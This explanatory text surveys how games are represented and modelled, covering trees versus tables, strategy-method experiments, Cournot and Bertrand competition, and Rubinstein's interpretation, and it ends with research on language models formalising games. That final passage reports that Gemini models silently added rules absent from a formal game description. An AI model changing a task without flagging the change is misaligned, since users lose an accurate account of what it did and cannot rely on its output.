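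The full table gives the same answer as the tree. Player 2 has four complete plans, and two of them start with the wrong choice, so picking a plan at random gives the right one with probability ¼. The prediction changes only when we merge those two plans and let the random player treat them as one option. Battigalli proves that the full table and the tree always give the same answer in this model, at least if the players have perfect recall. For the reduced table to match too, we have to give each merged plan a probability proportional to the number of full plans it replaces.

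The effect can be large in a centipede game. A player with three turns has 2³ = 8 full plans, four of which take the money at the first opportunity. Merging leaves four plans, only one of which does so. A player who chooses at random therefore takes the money at the first opportunity half the time in the tree but only a quarter of the time in the reduced table. Someone who expects to face such players has more reason to pass if she thinks in terms of the reduced table.

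Battigalli concludes that we shouldn't presume people will play two related games the same way unless we have a theory that implies it. Nash equilibrium gives the same answer for the tree, the full table and the reduced table, while the cognitive hierarchy model gives the same answer only for the tree and the full table. It therefore seems better to ask whether the table is sufficient for a particular theory than whether it is sufficient in general.

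### The same game on paper and in turns

Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, gave people two-person games both as trees and as tables. The presentation significantly affected what people chose, even though the equilibrium outcomes were the same throughout. People were much more likely to use and fear empty threats when the game was shown as a single simultaneous choice. To the experimenters' surprise, the effects were strongest in the simplest games, where it should have been easiest to see that the two versions were equivalent.

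The expected cost of the threat may help explain this result. Planning a price war costs an owner little on average if he thinks entry is unlikely, but starting one after a rival has entered costs him the full amount. If people make costly mistakes less often than minor ones, as in quantal response equilibrium, they should make empty threats more often when they choose plans in advance, and a rival would then be right to take the threat more seriously.

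Cooper and Van Huyck (2003), in *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation*, also found systematic differences between people's choices in trees and in tables. Their games were very simple, with two players, two actions each and perfect information.

People may respond to the order of moves even when it gives them no information about each other's choices. In the concert game, one person could choose first without the other seeing the choice. By Thompson's interchange of moves, it doesn't matter who goes first. But Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg (2000), in *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation*, think the pair are more likely to end up at the first mover's favourite event, because both know who went first. They cite experiments by Amnon Rapoport in support. Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent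 Games in Extensive Form*, reported that the order of play changed behaviour in experiments on public goods, shared resources and pure coordination, even though the trees had the same normal form. A theory of rational choice that uses only the table can be consistent with this when there are several equilibria, since it doesn't predict which one people will choose. But a modeller who wants to predict the choice has good reason to keep the order of moves.

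In the "strategy method", which goes back to Selten, experimenters ask people to state in advance what they would do at each point of a game. This lets experimenters learn about choices that actual play would seldom reach. They can instead let people respond to what the other player has really done. Psychologists and economists often call the first kind of decision cold and the second hot. Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods in *The strategy versus the direct response method* (2011). Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine gave mixed results. Stating a plan in advance is therefore often a fair substitute for playing in turns, but experimenters can't assume that it always will be.

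A difference between the methods doesn't always count against the theory. Chen and Schonger point out in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I* that the two methods are equivalent for the game in money, but not necessarily for the game in people's actual utilities. Someone who gets angry when another player treats him badly may be willing to pay to punish that player, but may feel none of that anger while filling in a form. His payoffs then differ between the two versions, so they are different games.

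Anger can't explain every difference, because the form itself also matters. Experimenters usually ask for reduced plans, such as "take the money at my second turn", because people find them easier to understand. According to Battigalli, a 2025 experiment by Hu and colleagues was the first to ask for full plans in games where the two kinds of plan differ. People who gave full plans behaved much like those who played in turn, with no significant difference, but people who chose among reduced plans behaved significantly differently. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts this pattern. Battigalli suggests making full plans easier to give by asking players about their last decision first and working backwards.

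## How does a modeller turn a real situation into a game?

Real situations don't come with a list of players and payoffs, so a modeller has to identify them. Rasmusen, in *Game Theory's Players-Actions-Payoffs and the Five W's of Newspaper Writing*, suggests that a modeller should work like a reporter, who has to tell readers who, what, when, where and why. The players are the "who", the actions and outcomes are the "what", the order of play is the "when", and the payoffs are the "why". "Where" has no counterpart. The idea came to him after his study group complained about a working paper whose author scattered parts of the firms' payoff functions through the text. He also passes on a warning that the economist Gary Becker routinely asked people presenting papers, "What's being maximized?"

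### Quantities or prices

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The market price is 120 minus their total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. In Cournot's model, each firm chooses how much to produce. Firm 1's profit is

q₁ × (120 − q₁ − q₂ − 30) = q₁(90 − q₁ − q₂),

which is highest at q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best output follows the same formula, and the only outputs that satisfy both equations are 30 each. The price is then 60, and each firm earns 30 × 30 = 900.

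Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that firms choose prices. Suppose customers buy from the cheaper firm and split equally if the prices are the same. If both firms charge 60, each sells 30 units and earns 900. But a firm that cuts its price to 59 sells 61 units at a profit of 29 each and earns 1,769. Undercutting raises a firm's profit at every shared price above 30, so in the only equilibrium both firms charge 30 and make no profit.

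Both games have the same customers and costs, and in both the firms want profit. Only the action sets differ, although, as Osborne notes, we have to write profit as a function of prices in Bertrand's game. The results differ because of what each firm expects its rival to keep fixed. In Cournot's game, a firm that produces more expects its rival to go on selling the same amount at the new, lower price, whereas in Bertrand's, a firm that cuts its price expects its rival to keep the old price and lose all its customers.

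The choice between the models depends on what the firms can change quickly. Suppose each firm has built a factory that can make only 30 units, and the firms then set prices. If both charge 60, neither gains by cutting its price, because it already sells all it can make. If one firm raises its price to p and the customers willing to pay the most buy the rival's 30 units, it sells 90 − p units at a profit of p − 30 each. Among prices of 60 or more, 60 gives it the highest total profit. Both charging 60 is therefore an equilibrium, and the firms charge Cournot's price even though they compete on price. A modeller would use Cournot's model for farmers who plant months before they sell and Bertrand's for sellers who can meet any demand at short notice.

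### Who counts as a player?

Suppose the two products are brands of one company. If head office chooses both outputs, there is one player. The best total output is 45, which gives a price of 75 and a profit of 2,025. If each brand has a manager who chooses its output and earns a bonus on that brand's profit alone, there are two players. The price is 60 again, and the company earns only 1,800. To choose the right model, we have to know who makes each decision and what that person gains from it.

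A modeller also has to decide whether to treat a country as one player. A government may accept a treaty that its parliament would vote down. If we treat the country as one player with the government's preferences, we will wrongly predict that the treaty comes into force.

The modeller also decides who is not a player. Osborne explains that in Hotelling's model of elections, only the candidates are players, and citizens vote for the candidate whose position is nearest their own. Suppose candidate A has 40 supporters, B has 35 and C has 25, and C's supporters prefer B to A. If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins. If C's supporters can decide together how to vote, they are a player too. Their best choice is to back B, who then wins by 60 to 40.

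### How finely should we divide the actions?

In Bertrand's model, firms can charge any price. If they are instead limited to multiples of 10, both charging 40 is an equilibrium. Each sells 40 units and earns 400, and undercutting to 30 would earn nothing. Both charging 50 is not an equilibrium, because each firm would earn 700 but could earn 800 by dropping to 40.

Both firms charging 30 is still an equilibrium, but 40 weakly dominates 30, since charging 30 never earns a profit and charging 40 sometimes does. With whole-number prices, the profitable equilibrium is at 31 and gives each firm only 44.50. Large price steps are therefore misleading if the modeller chose them only to keep the table small, though they are fine if real prices move in large steps.

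### What do the players care about?

Let the firms choose quantities again, but suppose each manager cares only about beating the other firm. A firm's payoff is now its own profit minus its rival's. For firm 1, this is

(q₁ − q₂)(90 − q₁ − q₂) = (90q₁ − q₁²) − (90q₂ − q₂²).

Firm 1 controls only the first bracket, which is highest at q₁ = 45, whatever firm 2 produces. Both firms produce 45, the price falls to 30, and neither makes a profit. The firms choose quantities, as in Cournot's model, but the result is the same as in Bertrand's. A manager whose bonus depends on ranking first in the industry could have payoffs like these, so Becker's question is worth asking even about firms.

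### Who observes what?

Suppose each firm wants to maximize its own profit, and firm 1 produces its output first. If firm 2 sees that output before choosing its own, it will produce (90 − q₁)/2. Firm 1 can plan on this, so its profit is q₁(90 − q₁)/2, which is highest when q₁ is 45. Firm 2 then produces 22.5 and the price is 52.5. Firm 1 earns 1,012.50 and firm 2 earns 506.25.

If firm 2 can't see firm 1's output, both produce 30 and earn 900, even though firm 1 still moves first. Being able to see that output therefore makes firm 2 worse off. The modeller has to find out what firm 2 can see and whether firm 1 knows this.

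### The players' picture or the rulebook

In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argues that a good model describes the relevant factors as the players perceive them, rather than as they are. He regards game theory as a study of the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, rather than an attempt to predict behaviour.

The two descriptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two neighbouring shops play the Prisoner's Dilemma every week, where Quiet means keeping prices high and Fink means cutting them, and both leases end in thirty years. The physical rules include a last week. Both shops will cut prices in that week whatever has happened before, so neither has a reason to keep prices high in the week before it. By backward induction, both shops cut prices from the first week.

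But the owners may never think about the last week. If they see no end to the game, each can keep prices high until the other shop cuts its prices, and then cut their own for good. A shop that cuts first gains 1 this week (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 in every later week (1 instead of 2). Cutting first isn't worthwhile if the owner always thinks there is at least an even chance of another week. In Rubinstein's view, the game without an end is the better model of these owners, even though their leases do end.

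A payoff table doesn't show how the players see their situation, so the modeller has to add that in words. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer argue that a game model consists of a formal structure and a story, and that the story helps the modeller build the game, interpret it and choose how to solve it. In the concert game, if the story is about two strangers, we have no reason to think that either will guess the other's choice correctly, so we can't rule out any outcome. We do have reason to look for a Nash equilibrium if the players are a couple who have gone out together for years.

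The opposing view, that the rules are given, is most convincing for auctions and elections, where a designer has chosen the game form. Suppose an auctioneer sells a painting to the highest bidder for the second-highest bid. Ann values it at 100 and Bob at 70. A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so no bid is ever better for her than her true value. If both bid their true values, Ann wins and pays 70.

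Now suppose Ann wrongly believes that winners pay their own bids, and she offers 60 in the hope of a bargain. Bob wins and pays 60. We need Ann's picture of the game to predict her bid, and the real rules to work out who gets the painting. (A hypergame is one way to write down such a difference.)

The rulebook may not list everything the bidders can do, either. If Ann pays Bob 20 to stay away, she can buy the painting for the lowest price the seller will accept. A designer who looked only at the written rules would have expected it to sell for 70.

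Rubinstein's view therefore seems right for explaining what people choose, even in an auction. But perceptions are harder to check than rules, so a modeller who relies on them has more freedom to pick a convenient game.

### Can a modeller explain anything?

The versions of our market above give prices of 30, 31, 40, 52.5, 60 and 75. A modeller who already knows the price can choose a version that fits and present it as an explanation. A price of 30 fits two versions, one where the firms compete on price and one where they choose quantities to beat each other.

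One reply is to measure the components separately, before looking at the result. For the firms, this could mean reading the managers' contracts. In an experiment, a second task can do the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma for dollars, a subject who values the other person's dollar at 60 cents stays quiet. If that is her reason, she should also give up $5 to give the other person $10, which is worth $6 to her, but refuse to give up $7. If she refuses both, this kind of altruism doesn't explain her silence.

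Another reply is to test the same explanation in several games. Suppose firm 1's unit cost falls to 20. If the firms compete on price, firm 1 can charge just under 30 and firm 2 will sell nothing. If they choose quantities to beat each other, firm 1 produces 50, firm 2 produces 45, and the price is 25. Firm 2 keeps selling at a loss of 5 per unit because producing less would raise firm 1's profit by more than it would reduce firm 2's loss. The two explanations fitted the original price equally well, but they now predict different sales for firm 2.

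Rubinstein can avoid the objection altogether, because a theory that isn't meant to predict behaviour can't fail by predicting it badly. Not all economists share his aim, and Rubinstein (2001) himself writes that economic theory "lacks an agreed-upon objective and interpretation". Anyone who takes his position also can't use the model to warn a regulator that a merger of our two firms would raise the price from 60 to 75. For someone who wants to give that warning, the objection is serious if the modeller fitted the game to a single price, but much weaker if she fixed its components beforehand and the same game also worked in a new case.

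### Games written by language models

Since 2024, researchers have tried to automate part of this work with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) showed GPT-4o one worked example and asked it to turn 110 descriptions of two-player games into logic programs. The syntax was correct in 98% of cases and the meaning in 88%. Most of the errors in meaning were wrong payoffs.

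*Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) tested a later system with two models. Both got the meaning right in 86% of cases when the description gave numerical payoffs, but in only 67–68% when it didn't. For Matching Pennies without numbers, the figure was about a third, perhaps because some descriptions named the winner without adding that the other player loses.

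Information sets are another common source of errors. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) had GPT-4o write trees for 18 games, with five tries at each. It got all seven games with perfect information right at least once, but only two of the eleven with imperfect information. When they added a separate step for finding the information sets, it got all 18 right at least once and 11 of them right on all five tries.

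For larger games, a language model can write a program that runs the game. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) obtained correct programs for all five of their perfect-information games, but their program for gin rummy got only about three-quarters of the test moves right. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o without letting it correct its code. The code passed 98% of the checks on its form, 34% of those on the game's rules and 14% of those on hidden information. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

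Passing such tests may not be enough, because a program can be accurate on randomly played games and still be inadequate for choosing good moves, as *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows. Language models may also change the game without flagging the change. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), Gemini models received a formal description that lacked two common-sense rules and applied those rules anyway. Whoever wrote the description may well have intended them, but the game as written was playable without them.
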